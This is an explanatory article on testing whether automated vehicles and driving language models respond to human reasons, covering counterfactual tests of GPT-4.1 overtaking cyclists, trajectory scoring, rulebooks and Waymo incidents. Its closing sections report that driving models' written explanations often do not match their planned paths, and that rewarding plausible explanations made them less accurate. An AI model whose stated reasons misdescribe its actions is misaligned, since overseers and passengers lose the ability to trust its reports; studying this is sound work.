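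The tester then makes copies of the basic scene, each differing from it in one reason. Suppose that in the basic scene the line is dashed, the lane is visibly empty for 300 metres, nobody is behind, and the car has followed the cyclist for 30 seconds.

| Change to the basic scene | Reason affected | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| An oncoming car is four seconds away | Danger of a head-on collision | Follow |
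| The cyclist signals a turn 50 metres ahead | Benefit of passing | Follow |
| A solid line replaces the dashed one | Traffic law | Follow, or pass only for a larger benefit |
| The car has followed for 3 seconds, not 30 | Cyclist's discomfort | Less hurry to pass |
| The passenger is late | Passenger's time | Perhaps pass sooner, but never with less room |
| A different poster hangs by the road | None | No change |

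The poster is a control. If changing it affects the car's behaviour as much as changing whether the passenger is late, the tester hasn't learned whether the car responds to lateness. Tests of language models need another control, because adding a sentence that says the passenger is late also makes the instructions longer. Another version of the instructions should instead include an equally long sentence about something irrelevant, such as what the passenger is listening to on the radio.

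It is difficult to change only one feature of a scenario at a time. Road authorities tend to paint solid lines where drivers can't see far, so a car may treat the line as a sign of a hidden bend. A vehicle behind adds social pressure, but it also adds danger if its driver starts to overtake at the same moment. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana and colleagues kept the pictures of the road fixed and varied the time to collision given in the text from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds. The same pictures fit all those times only if the closing speed varies fivefold, and a model that relies on the pictures may barely respond to the change.

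The tester also has to choose values on both sides of the point where a reason begins to matter. *CARE-Drive* used following times of 12, 18 and 24 seconds. These fall on both sides of 15 seconds, when drivers are assumed to become impatient, but all exceed 10 seconds, when the cyclist's discomfort is assumed to begin. The design can therefore show whether a model responds to more discomfort, but not whether it distinguishes some discomfort from none. The range for the oncoming car is better. In measurements the paper cites, real drivers completed such overtakes with an average of 3.3 seconds to spare, a value well inside that range.

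A similar problem arises if the car always makes the same choice in the basic scene. If it overtakes every time, for example, making the passenger late cannot make it overtake more often. Testers should first do trial runs to find a version of the scene in which the car sometimes overtakes and sometimes follows, or in which a small change in the gap alters its decision.

### How many cases it takes

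Changing one reason at a time does not reveal how reasons combine. A car might respond to the passenger's lateness only when nobody is behind, for example. To find every such combination, a tester has to run a full factorial design, which includes each possible combination of values. The number of cases is the product of the numbers of values. *CARE-Drive* used five times to collision, two settings for a vehicle behind, two for the passenger's hurry, three following times and two lengths of explanation:

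5 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 120 cases

Because a language model can answer differently each time, the researchers ran every case 30 times, for a total of 3,600 runs. Even with 30 runs per case, the margin of error is about ±18 percentage points when the model overtakes half the time. A computer can complete all the runs in a day, whereas a test track would need 600 hours at ten minutes per run.

*CARE-Drive* always gave the model all 13 categories of reasons together, so it cannot show which of them made a difference. Testing every combination of them would take 2^13, or 8,192, cases and nearly 246,000 runs. A fractional design uses only a carefully chosen part of that full set. With 32 cases, a tester can estimate the effect of each category without confusing it with the joint effect of any two, but can't separate many of these joint effects from one another. It therefore makes sense to start with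 the small design and then test all combinations of the three or four categories that turn out to matter.

Testing only versions of the cyclist scene won't show how a car behaves in other situations. Software could learn to handle bicycles well and still block a junction. Suryana and colleagues suggest another everyday conflict, in which coming to a full stop at an empty junction obeys the law but delays the passenger. One of the experts described a conflict between customs. Cyclists in the Netherlands usually ride on unless a pedestrian clearly steps into the road, but people in California might think that wrong. Setting the same scene in both places would test whether a car adapts to local customs.

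*Triangulating the future* provides a wider pool of 20 typical encounters between cyclists and automated vehicles, in four groups. The researchers compiled them from earlier studies, group interviews with eight experts and a questionnaire. They were interested in safety, so in some encounters all the reasons may favour the same manoeuvre, and a tester would have to add a conflict to those. It would also help to choose the scenarios before seeing how the car performs and to keep some secret from its developers, who could otherwise tune the software to pass.

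### Two incidents as test cases

Real incidents are another source of scenarios, with the advantage that nobody designed them to make a point. In autumn 2025, NHTSA began investigating Waymo after one of its driverless cars in Atlanta passed a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and along its other side. Waymo said the bus was partly blocking a driveway and that its flashing lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's position. The school district in Austin, Texas, separately counted at least 19 illegal school bus passes by Waymo cars that school year, and in December the company recalled its software.

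There was no real conflict of reasons here. The law, the children's safety and any parent's wishes all required the car to wait, and the only reason to drive on was to save somebody perhaps a minute, but the cars still failed to wait. Such a scene is worth including because a car that gets an easy case wrong should not earn credit for subtle behaviour around cyclists. It can also be run in matched versions, one with the lights in plain view and another in which the car can see only a stationary school bus and children beside it. A car that waits in the first and drives on in the second is responding to the lights, when it should also be responding to the children.

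The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 is a better example of conflict. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and some of Waymo's cars stopped in the road and added to the congestion. The company explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at about the same time that replies came late.

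Caution was a good reason to ask, and on a normal day one car's short wait would have bothered hardly anyone. But with many cars waiting, the people stuck behind them had a strong reason to want them to move or at least pull over. A tester could recreate this conflict at a single dark junction by varying how long the reply takes, from five seconds to five minutes, and whether the car has room to pull over. Another version could add a fire engine coming up behind. A car that waits in the same spot in every version is not responding to the people it holds up.

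## Scoring a manoeuvre against people's reasons

Comparing a car's choice with a reference decision gives only a yes or a no. Researchers at Delft have therefore tried to score how well each possible trajectory serves the people concerned, which can show how much two safe trajectories differ. But to calculate the score, somebody has to decide how many seconds of the driver's time a metre of room for the cyclist is worth.

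### Adding up reasons

In an early attempt, *A Conceptual Control System Description of Cooperative and Automated Driving*, Calvert and Mecacci (2020) defined the amount of meaningful human control as tracking plus tracing. Tracking is the sum of a safety reason, which depends on the car's speed and its distance from the cyclist and the centre line, and a duration reason, which falls as the car takes longer to pass. Tracing is knowledge multiplied by capacity, because they thought neither has value without the other.

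In their simulation, a car met a wobbling cyclist 200 times and had up to a minute to pass each time. It overtook once the safety score was high enough relative to the falling duration score, and it could not abort. If the cyclist swerved into its path, the model recorded a "bad experience" and the car aimed to leave one centimetre more room in future. Bad experiences became rarer and the total score rose, but part of that rise was automatic because the knowledge term increases with every encounter, regardless of the outcome.

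The safety formula also seems to contain an error. It uses the logarithm of the gap divided by the speed, which is negative for gaps of about a metre at 12 metres per second, and the model sets negative values to zero. A car with a safety score of zero would never have overtaken, so the simulation presumably used a different version of the formula.

Calvert and Mecacci call the decision to add the terms with equal weights arbitrary, and they know of no evidence for or against it. Adding lets a surplus in one term make up for a deficit in another. Tracking can reach about 2 and tracing only 1, so a car that served both reasons perfectly but nobody understood could get two points out of three, although the theory requires both tracking and tracing.

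### From a moment to a score

Suryana and colleagues kept the sum but added weights, an average over time and a penalty for neglecting anyone. In their version of the scene, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a rural road with two 3.5-metre lanes, a 30 km/h speed limit and no oncoming traffic. The score includes three people's reasons: those of a policymaker who wants cars to keep to their lane, a driver who wants to save time, and the cyclist.

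Each person has a reason function, which gives a score between 0 and 1 at every moment. The score is 1 while the car stays within some limit. Beyond the limit, it shrinks exponentially as e^(−0.2x), where x is the size of the excess.

| Person | The score is 1 while | Beyond that, x is |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | The car is on its own side of the centre line | Metres over the line |
| Driver | The car is not close behind the cyclist, or has not been there for long | Seconds over the time limit |
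| Cyclist, safety | The car is farther away than the safe distance | Metres inside the safe distance |
| Cyclist, comfort | The car is beyond the safe distance, or has not been inside it for long | Seconds over the time limit |

Multiplying the two cyclist scores gives a single one. The method then averages each person's score over the whole trajectory, multiplies each average by that person's weight, and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1. Finally, it multiplies the total by a balance factor B, which is 1 when the weights are equal:

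S = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + w₃F₃)

Here w is a person's weight and F is that person's average score. The general version also lets each person have several reasons, each with its own weight.

In simulation, Suryana and colleagues scored four manoeuvres: following the cyclist, and overtaking with a small, medium or large gap. With equal weights, the small-gap overtake scored highest and following scored lowest. They take this as a sign that overtaking with minimal clearance satisfies the tracking requirement better than staying behind. But they also say the small-gap overtake shows limited concern for the cyclist, so the result needs an explanation.

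### Why the narrowest pass won

The averaging explains much of this, because a short intrusion barely lowers the average while a long wait lowers it substantially. If the car is one metre inside the cyclist's safe distance, the score for that moment is e^(−0.2), or 0.82. If this lasts for one second out of twenty, the average is still 0.99. When the car has followed for ten seconds over the time limit, the score for that moment is e^(−2), or 0.14, and it has already been low for several seconds.

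The text of the scoring paper gives no values for the limits, so this example takes them from a companion paper on supervising the car's planner. There, Suryana and colleagues set the cyclist's limits at 8 metres and 5 seconds and the driver's at 12 metres and 10 seconds. Suppose we score 20 seconds of driving once a second, treating the car and the bicycle as points. The car either stays 7 metres behind the cyclist or passes with a gap of one or two metres. Each pass includes three seconds within 8 metres of the cyclist, with the car 4 metres behind, then alongside, then 4 metres ahead. During those seconds, the narrow pass takes the car half a metre over the centre line and the wide pass a metre and a half. The last row adds a car that follows from farther back.

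| Trajectory | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow 7 m behind | 1.000 | 0.695 | 0.380 | 0.692 |
| Pass with a 1 m gap | 0.986 | 1.000 | 0.908 | 0.965 |
| Pass with a 2 m gap | 0.961 | 1.000 | 0.914 | 0.959 |
| Follow 13 m behind | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first three rows are in the same order as in the simulation, with the narrow pass at the top and close following at the bottom. Close following scores badly because it lowers two people's scores. The wide pass scores below the narrow one because the extra metre of room raises the cyclist's average by only 0.006 and lowers the policymaker's by 0.025.

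Most cyclists would probably value that metre more highly. The method undervalues it because it uses the same safe distance for following and passing. Eight metres is a sensible distance for a car behind a bicycle, but no car can leave eight metres to the side on a road that is seven metres wide. Every pass is therefore far inside the limit, where another metre makes little difference to the score. But if the limit were two metres, a car could follow three metres behind the cyclist indefinitely without losing points on the cyclist's score.

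The shared decay constant has a similar effect. Because it is 0.2 for both metres and seconds, coming a metre too close to the cyclist lowers the score at that moment as much as going a metre over the line or waiting a second too long. Suryana and colleagues say users can adjust the constants, but nobody has measured whether people would accept these trade-offs.

Suryana's dissertation allows for other ways of combining the moments. One could count only each person's worst moment, so that averaging would not hide a brief scare. The narrow pass would still score higher than the wide one in this example, by 0.72 to 0.68, so the reason functions are a bigger problem here than the averaging.

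The last row of the table shows a loophole. A car that follows from 13 metres gets a perfect score, even if it stays there for an hour, because the function only counts time spent closer than that, for both the driver and the cyclist. Dropping back does help the cyclist, but the driver's reason was supposed to be saving time, and the function measures impatience at close range instead of delay. A planner that could choose this trajectory would rank it above every overtake.

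None of the functions includes oncoming traffic either. Going a metre over the line incurs a penalty of 0.18 for that moment, whether the other lane is empty or a lorry is approaching. The policymaker's score therefore measures only compliance, not safety. This need not make the car dangerous, because its planner has its own methods for avoiding collisions.

### Weights and the balance factor

Suryana and colleagues also tried other weights. Extra weight for the driver favoured the small gap, extra weight for the cyclist favoured the large gap, and extra weight for the policymaker favoured following. Small changes in the weights could abruptly switch the preferred trajectory, so the researchers conclude that no trajectory is best under all weightings.

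In the worked example, leaving aside the option where the car drops back to 13 metres, the wide pass scores higher than the narrow one only if the cyclist has more than four times the policymaker's weight. If the driver and cyclist have equal weights, the policymaker needs about 97% of the total for close following to score higher than the narrow pass. A designer who wanted the car to respect solid lines would therefore have to give the driver and cyclist almost no weight.

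The balance factor is supposed to discourage this kind of imbalance. It has two parts. The first starts from the root-mean-square difference between the actual weights and the ideal ones, which are normally equal. It divides that difference by the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights (0.577 for three people) and subtracts the result from 1. The second part is the smallest ratio of anyone's weight to their ideal weight. For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the calculation is:

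B = (1 − 0.189/0.577) × (0.2/0.333) = 0.673 × 0.6 = 0.404

The paper gives 0.487 for these weights, and Suryana repeats that figure next to the same formula in chapter 4 of the dissertation. Leaving out the division by 0.577 produces this value. If the code contains the same error, the published plot of the balance factor is also wrong.

A more serious problem is that B depends only on the weights, so for a given set of weights it multiplies every trajectory's score by the same number and cannot change how the trajectories rank. If one trajectory scores 0.80 and another 0.70, multiplying both by 0.404 gives 0.32 and 0.28. The formulas in the dissertation work the same way.

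The only exception is a weight of zero, which makes B zero and every score zero. Suryana and colleagues report that when one person has no weight, all scores converge and no clear preference emerges. But a policymaker and a driver could still have a clear preference without the cyclist, and the scores would not show it because they have all been multiplied by zero.

B can still help compare sets of weights, and Suryana and colleagues discuss using it to favour some weightings over others. Even then, equal weights count as the ideal. The dissertation's principle from the expert interviews is that the safety of the most vulnerable road users comes first, but giving the cyclist extra weight to reflect this would lower B. Reporting B separately would be clearer, because a reader who sees only a final score of 0.40 cannot tell whether the car drove badly or drove perfectly but was scored with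 unequal weights.

Giving each person a fair weight also doesn't guarantee that each is treated fairly. In the example, the cyclist has a third of the weight, but a planner could still choose a trajectory that scores very badly for the cyclist if the other two scores were high enough. Setting a minimum for each person's score would prevent that.

Suryana and colleagues also suggest working backwards from a car's choice to the weights that could have produced it, which might let a regulator examine a car without seeing its source code. Usually, a wide range of weights would fit the choice. If a car chose the wide pass over the other two manoeuvres, the regulator could infer that the cyclist counted for more than four times as much as the policymaker, but could infer almost nothing about the driver's weight. The inference would also depend on having the right reason functions.

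### Replanning when a score drops

The supervision paper by Suryana and colleagues does set a minimum score for each person. The system calculates the three scores continuously while the car drives, and searches for a new path as soon as any of them falls below 0.7.

Without this supervision, the simulated car followed the cyclist in a stop-and-go pattern and reached its goal in 35 seconds. It never left its lane, but the driver's score had fallen to zero by the end. When the same car was supervised, the driver's score dropped below 0.7 after about 11.5 seconds. The car then briefly crossed into the other lane, passed the cyclist and reached its goal after 18 seconds. All three scores returned to 1 once it was back in its lane.

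The car's planner looks for the path with the lowest total penalty, based on length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and traffic rules. Normally the penalty for breaking rules is so high that the planner treats a forbidden lane almost like a wall. When a low score triggers replanning, the system can temporarily lower that penalty, which opens up the other lane. The scores therefore determined when the car reconsidered its path, but the programmers had already decided what it could do next. Lowering the penalty makes sense when the driver is impatient, but it would be a strange response to a low score for the policymaker. Suryana and colleagues say that choosing systematically among the alternatives was beyond the scope of this work, and the scoring method addresses that task.

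The figure of 0.7 means little without the decay constant. With a constant of 0.2, a score falls to 0.7 about 1.8 seconds or 1.8 metres past the limit, and halving the constant would double that time or distance. The limits are also uncertain. Here the driver becomes impatient after 10 seconds and the cyclist uncomfortable after 5, whereas *CARE-Drive* assumes 15 and 10. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a lower threshold could leave a mismatch uncorrected for longer, while a higher one could make the car replan too often.

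On the seven-metre road from the scoring paper, the policymaker's threshold would be very lenient. A car in the middle of the opposite lane is 1.75 metres over the line and scores 0.705, so it could drive there indefinitely without triggering a replan on the policymaker's behalf.

The cyclist's threshold has the opposite problem. To keep that score at 0.7, the car would have to stay more than six metres from the bicycle, so any normal overtake should trigger another replan while the car is alongside. In the simulation, the car completed the pass anyway, perhaps because replanning produced the same path. In the dissertation, Suryana recommends studying whether the controller stays stable when the supervisor intervenes repeatedly.

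These figures assume a corrected version of the cyclist's safety formula. The supervision paper subtracts the two distances in the wrong order, so the score rises as the car gets closer. On a scale that ends at 1, the score would be 1.22 when the car is one metre inside the limit and almost 5 at contact. The scoring paper has the correct formula, and the dissertation has the error in chapter 3 but the correct formula in chapter 4. The simulation probably used the correct formula, because Suryana and colleagues report that the scores fell as the car passed close to the cyclist.

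### Ranking the reasons instead

With all these scores, a large enough gain for one person can outweigh a loss for another. Some losses seem wrong to trade in this way. For example, few people would accept a car hitting a cyclist, however much time that saved drivers.

An alternative is to rank the reasons. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues describe the method they used for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with 0 for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that it violates less. When the rules are ranked in a single line, this works like alphabetical order, so a lower-ranked rule matters only if both trajectories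 violate every higher-ranked rule equally.

In one of their examples, a car comes upon an obstacle too late to stop and can avoid a crash only by crossing a double solid line. The car crosses because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule against crossing. The size of the violation still matters within each rule. If a collision is unavoidable, for instance, a rule that measures the energy transferred to human bodies will make the car slow down as much as it can.

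Censi and colleagues also tested two rankings of the rules in a scene where a car passes a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. When the ranking was reversed, the car stayed in its lane and passed closer than the clearance rule allowed.

The cyclist scene works in much the same way. Suppose one rule requires a gap of at least 1.5 metres when passing, another forbids crossing the line, and a third penalises delay. The car can again follow the cyclist, pass with a one-metre gap or pass with a two-metre gap.

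| Order of priority, highest first | Chosen manoeuvre |
|---|---|
| Room for the cyclist, solid line, delay | Follow |
| Room for the cyclist, delay, solid line | Pass with a 2 m gap |
| Delay, solid line, room for the cyclist | Pass with a 1 m gap |

The narrow pass won under equal weights, but under the rulebook it wins only if the cyclist's room is ranked last. The rulebook is easier to argue about than the weights, because a cyclist who sees the last row knows exactly what to object to, while hardly anyone could predict the effect of three equal weights and a decay constant of 0.2.

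Strict ranking can be too rigid, however. If the solid line ranks above the cyclist's discomfort at having a car close behind, the car will follow for an hour rather than cross the line. If the discomfort ranks higher, the car will cross to prevent even a moment of it. A designer can soften this by counting only the time beyond, say, one minute. The designer has then decided that a minute of close following justifies crossing the line, which is still an exchange rate, but one that anybody can read.

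The clearance rule needs a similar cut-off. Without one, a car that ranked it above the rule about the line would keep moving over to gain another centimetre. Censi and colleagues avoid this by counting a violation only when the gap is smaller than a set minimum.

Rulebooks don't eliminate weights either. If two rules have the same rank and each favours a different trajectory, the rulebook leaves the choice open. Developers may then combine the two rules into a weighted sum. In another of the nuTonomy experiments, adjusting the relative weight of two such rules changed where the car switched lanes near a junction. The company's working rulebook had about 15 rules, but Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all driving in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. Many rules would therefore share a group, and developers would still have to resolve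 any conflicts among them.

A mixture of the two methods seems best for the cyclist scene. Avoiding a collision and leaving a minimum gap could rank above everything else, and weights could settle the smaller trade-off between comfort and delay. Since the experts disagreed about the solid line, a tester could calculate the result twice, once with the line ranked above the weighted reasons and once with it included among them, and publish both. Surveys and experiments would have to establish whether people's own judgements follow such an order.

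Censi and colleagues think that national regulations, not engineers, should set the most important priorities, especially those on safety and liability, after a public debate. They would leave the remaining details to manufacturers. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes a related worry, that cars programmed to break traffic rules would shift authority from elected legislators to designers. The weights raise the same worry less visibly, because whoever gives the policymaker a third of the total has decided how much the law counts, possibly without noticing.

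### Limits that the researchers acknowledge

In the scoring paper, Suryana and colleagues at Delft acknowledge that equal weights are a simplification and that their method does not determine the right ones. They tested it with only one car and one cyclist, without dense traffic or other road users to negotiate with.

They also point out that a scoring function may misrepresent the reason it is meant to capture. Theirs treats crossing the line as a matter of degree, but a police officer might see it as simply legal or illegal. This could change the result. If the policymaker's score in the worked example fell to 0 whenever the car was over the line at all, both passes would lose the same amount and the wide one would score higher.

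The functions are uncalibrated. Suryana chose exponential decay because it is conceptually clear, and recommends experiments to estimate the real curves from people's behaviour, physical reactions and answers. The interviewers did some of the groundwork when they asked the experts to score one overtake at seven separate moments, but a proper calibration would need real cyclists and many more people. It might also produce several curves instead of one, since Suryana found that people differ considerably in how they interpret the same driving.

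The scoring paper suggests that authorities could use the method when approving new vehicles. Suryana is more cautious in the dissertation, writing that choosing the people, their weights and an acceptable score takes normative judgement and expert oversight, and that the results do not support using the framework directly in regulation. Direct regulatory use would first require common standards, large-scale validation and agreement between institutions on how the scores should complement the existing approval process.

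## Changing the reasons and observing the decision

A high score shows that a manoeuvre suits the people in the scene, but the car may have chosen it without responding to their reasons. To check, a tester can run a counterfactual test, which involves changing one reason, keeping the rest of the scene fixed and observing whether the decision changes. Suryana and colleagues built *CARE-Drive*, released in February 2026, to run such tests on vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text.

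*CARE-Drive* gives the model a simulated picture of the road from the driver's seat and a description of the traffic in words and numbers. The instructions say that the model is the decision-making part of an automated vehicle and must choose between overtaking the cyclist and staying behind, then explain its choice. The researchers change only the inputs and record the outputs, so the method works on commercial models whose internal workings nobody outside the company can examine.

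### Choosing the prompt

A language model's answer can depend on the wording of the question. In the first stage, called calibration, the researchers therefore looked for a prompt that gives stable answers in line with the experts' reference decision. They compared three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and three ways of asking. The model either answered directly, reasoned step by step ("chain of thought"), or set out the benefits and risks of each option before choosing ("tree of thought"). In the test scene, the opposite lane was empty, nobody was behind the car, and it had followed the cyclist for 24 seconds.

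The researchers ran these prompts with and without a written policy stating human reasons. The policy covered all 13 categories from the expert interviews. It always put avoiding physical harm first and gave the model principles for weighing the other reasons when they conflicted.

Without the statement, no model overtook in any run, whichever way the researchers asked. With it, the number of overtakes in 30 runs was as follows:

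| Way of asking, with reasons stated | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Chain of thought | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Tree of thought | 30 | 25 | 11 |

A jump from 0 to 30 out of 30 is far beyond chance. The statement did not work on every model, though. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest, never overtook when it answered directly, and overtook in only about a third of runs when it reasoned first.

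The researchers then kept the largest model and tried it on three scenes, once with no limit on the explanation and once with a request for a few sentences. These are the shares of runs in which it overtook:

| Scene | Way of asking | No limit | Few sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty lane, nobody behind | Chain of thought | 50% | 97% |
| Empty lane, nobody behind | Tree of thought | 77% | 97% |
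| Oncoming car, 8.5 s to collision | Chain of thought | 30% | 0% |
| Oncoming car, 8.5 s to collision | Tree of thought | 93% | 0% |
| Empty lane, car behind | Chain of thought | 17% | 10% |
| Empty lane, car behind | Tree of thought | 40% | 3% |

The researchers chose the tree of thought for the second stage because it overtook at least as often as the chain of thought in every condition but one, and they counted every overtake as agreement with the experts. But the experts had judged a scene with an empty opposite lane, and their judgment may not apply when a car is coming. Overtaking with 8.5 seconds to spare may well be reasonable, since real drivers leave much less, but the researchers would need to ask experts about that scene before counting it as agreement.

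With unlimited explanations, the chosen prompt led to overtaking in 77% of runs when the lane was empty and in 93% when a car was coming. The difference could be chance, but an oncoming car should not make crossing the lines more likely. With the rejected prompt, the rate fell from 50% to 30%. Suryana and colleagues call this a collapse, although it looks more like caution about the oncoming car.

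The paper also describes the calibration inconsistently. According to the methods section, the model's explanations had no length limit, but according to the results section, they were a few sentences long. The 30 out of 30 in the first table fits the results section's description much better, because the same scene later produced 97% with short explanations but only 50% or 77% with unlimited ones. So the perfect agreement probably came from short explanations, whereas most of the overtaking in the second stage happened with unlimited ones.

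### Varying the traffic

In the second stage, the researchers kept the prompt and the scene with the oncoming car the same and changed only the text. They ran all 120 combinations of time to collision, whether there was a car behind, whether a passenger was in a hurry, following time, and length of explanation.

They summarised the 3,600 decisions with a logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the log-odds of overtaking. If p is the probability of overtaking, the fitted equation is:

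ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.953 + 3.015T + 1.330B − 0.872U − 0.049F − 4.184L

T rises from 0 to 1 as the time to collision rises from 1.7 to 8.5 seconds, and F rises from 0 to 1 as the following time rises from 12 to 24 seconds. B, U and L are either 0 or 1. B is 1 if there is a car behind, U is 1 if the passenger is in a hurry, and L is 1 if the model has to keep its explanation short.

When every variable is 0, the log-odds are −1.953, so p = 1 / (1 + e^1.953), or 12.4%. Raising the time to collision to 8.5 seconds adds 3.015, which brings the log-odds to 1.062 and the probability to 74.3%. Asking for a short explanation, with nothing on the road changed, then subtracts 4.184, which brings the log-odds to −3.122 and the probability to 4.2%.

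The coefficients are easier to compare in seconds. Dividing each by 3.015 and multiplying by 6.8 seconds, the width of the tested range, gives the change in time to collision that would have had the same effect.

| Change | Coefficient | 95% interval | Same effect as a time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision of 8.5 s, not 1.7 s | 3.015 | 2.687 to 3.343 | 6.8 s longer |
| Car behind | 1.330 | 1.116 to 1.545 | 3.0 s longer |
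| Passenger in a hurry | −0.872 | −1.081 to −0.663 | 2.0 s shorter |
| Following for 24 s, not 12 s | −0.049 | −0.299 to 0.201 | 0.1 s shorter |
| Short explanation | −4.184 | −4.529 to −3.840 | 9.4 s shorter |

Asking for a short explanation affected the model's decision more than varying the safety margin across the entire range the researchers tried. The effect of a car behind is also worrying. By this equation, the model had a 50% chance of overtaking at 6.1 seconds with no car behind, but at 3.1 seconds with one, even though its instructions put avoiding harm above everything else.

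Following time made no significant difference, and the narrow interval means that its average effect was small at most within the range tested.

These figures are averages from a simple equation, which assumes that each factor shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the others are. The data do not quite fit that assumption. For instance, after 18 or 24 seconds of following, overtaking levelled off or declined at the longest times to collision. In the first stage, the model overtook in 93% of runs in a case for which the equation predicts about 73%. The intervals are probably also too narrow for generalising beyond these exact prompts, because all 30 runs of a case share the same wording. Testers could write each case in several ways and treat the wording as a source of variation.

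### Does the model respond to reasons?

*CARE-Drive*'s best evidence is for covariation, the claim that the decision changes in the right direction when a reason changes. Overtaking rose steeply with time to collision, as it should. Choosing a prompt that favoured overtaking could have inflated all the percentages, but it is hard to see how it would have produced the rise. Choosing the prompt on one set of scenes and testing it on another would remove the doubt.

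However, the time was given as a number in the text, so the result shows that GPT-4.1 can act on a written "8.5 seconds" but not that it can see how far away a car is. A video that matched each stated time would test both.

The model responded less appropriately to the other reasons. A passenger's hurry made overtaking less likely, when it should have made it slightly more likely or left it unchanged. Perhaps the model treats any mention of haste as a warning sign. Replacing that mention with a neutral sentence of the same length would help to check this. The cyclist's growing discomfort had no detectable effect.

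The car behind raised the odds of overtaking in the stage with an oncoming car, but cut overtaking from 77% to 40% in the stage where the lane was empty. It is hard to think of a reason that would justify both effects. To explain the difference, the researchers would have to vary the car behind and the oncoming car in a single experiment.

The effect of explanation length seems to be strong evidence against selectivity, the claim that irrelevant changes do not affect the decision. A driver who overtook or stayed back depending on how briefly they had to justify it afterwards would not be following reasons. But language models do some of their reasoning in the text they write, so asking for a brief explanation may be more like giving a person less time to think. To test this, the model could reason at length in private and then report its decision in one sentence. If the decision still changed,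 shortening the report would itself be affecting the decision.

More thinking did not clearly improve the decisions, either. With short explanations, the model almost always overtook on the empty road and never overtook in front of an oncoming car, which many passengers would prefer.

The model also took 17 to 20 seconds to answer when its explanations had no length limit, and by then the traffic would have changed. So when Suryana and colleagues connected the model to a driving simulator, they used short explanations and asked the model at least twice, and a third time if the first two answers disagreed. The simulated car overtook when the road was empty and stayed behind when a car was coming. This shows that such a model can direct a simulated car, but it adds little evidence about whether the model responds to reasons.

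*CARE-Drive* describes reasons as causally influencing decisions in its abstract but disclaims any causal conclusion in its discussion. The experiment probably supports a narrower causal claim. The researchers added the statement and kept everything else the same, so the statement did cause the overtaking, but they can't tell which part of it did so, or whether its meaning mattered in the way they hoped. A text that presents the law as one consideration among many may simply act as permission to break it. All 360 explanations the researchers checked described crossing the lines as illegal, so the model was not overlooking the rule.

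One useful control prompt could say only that the car may cross the lines when it is safe. Others could leave out one reason at a time, or replace the whole statement with an equally long text about something else. The most informative control would reverse a reason, for example by stating that this cyclist does not mind having a car behind. If the model overtook just as often with that prompt, the cyclist's comfort was not the reason it overtook.

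GPT-4.1 was already outdated when the study appeared. Suryana and colleagues left out the newer GPT-5.2 because of access and cost. The percentages therefore may not describe current models, but anyone can repeat the tests on newer models.

### When the car explains itself

The models in *CARE-Drive* recommend a manoeuvre but do not plan a path. Vision-language-action models do both, and many write a short explanation before producing the trajectory that the car should follow. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one that plans about six seconds ahead and has driven a test car in city traffic. A passenger who reads "nudge right to avoid the construction barriers" will assume that the barriers are why the car is moving over. Researchers have started to test such causal claims by editing either the explanation or the scene.

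There is reason to doubt Alpamayo-R1's explanations of its decisions, because it learned to explain itself from reconstructions by annotators who were not driving. Its training data include 700,000 video clips with written explanations, some by people and most by AI models such as GPT-5. The annotators were sensibly limited to causes from the two seconds before the decision, but they worked out the decision itself by watching what the driver did next.

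NVIDIA also rewarded the model during training when its explanation matched its path. A program converted the path into simple actions, such as braking or steering left, and compared them with the behaviour the explanation described. The model scored 1 if the two agreed in both speed and direction, and 0 otherwise.

| Training of a small version of Alpamayo-R1 | Quality of explanation (0 to 5) | Match between explanation and path (0 to 1) |
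|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 |
| Plus a reward for good explanations | 4.5 | 0.53 |
| Plus a reward for matching the path | 4.5 | 0.85 |

The middle row shows that judging a driving model by how sensible it sounds can be misleading. Rewarding good explanations made them better but less accurate about the car's behaviour. The second reward fixed the mismatch, but that doesn't show that the explanation determines the path. The two could agree simply because the model derives both from the same images.

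Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested the connection by removing information. They trained versions of several models on about 50,000 driving scenes. The full version received camera images and a text giving the car's speed, recent movement and route, and had to write out its reasoning before planning. It scored 92.56 out of 100 on planning. A version that planned without reasoning scored 92.58, and one with neither reasoning nor images scored 92.92. Without the text about speed, movement and route, the score fell to 54.56.

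They also replaced the decision in the full model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, and the score barely changed (92.39). They conclude that the reasoning is a by-product of training and does not guide the plan.

That may be right, but a test that a blind model can pass is a poor way to detect the effects of reasoning. Most cars keep doing roughly the same thing over the next three seconds, so a model can score well by extending the recent path. In a second experiment, whose result is harder to explain away, the researchers mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent movement, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and left the images unchanged. In every case they inspected, the written reasoning still argued for the correct direction while the planned path went the other way.

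### Editing the explanation

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) measured how far the planned path moves, which is more sensitive than a score. They let four existing models write their explanations, changed the text, and had each model plan again from the same images. One edit replaced the decision in the text with a different one, such as changing "nudge left" to "nudge right". Another deleted all the text.

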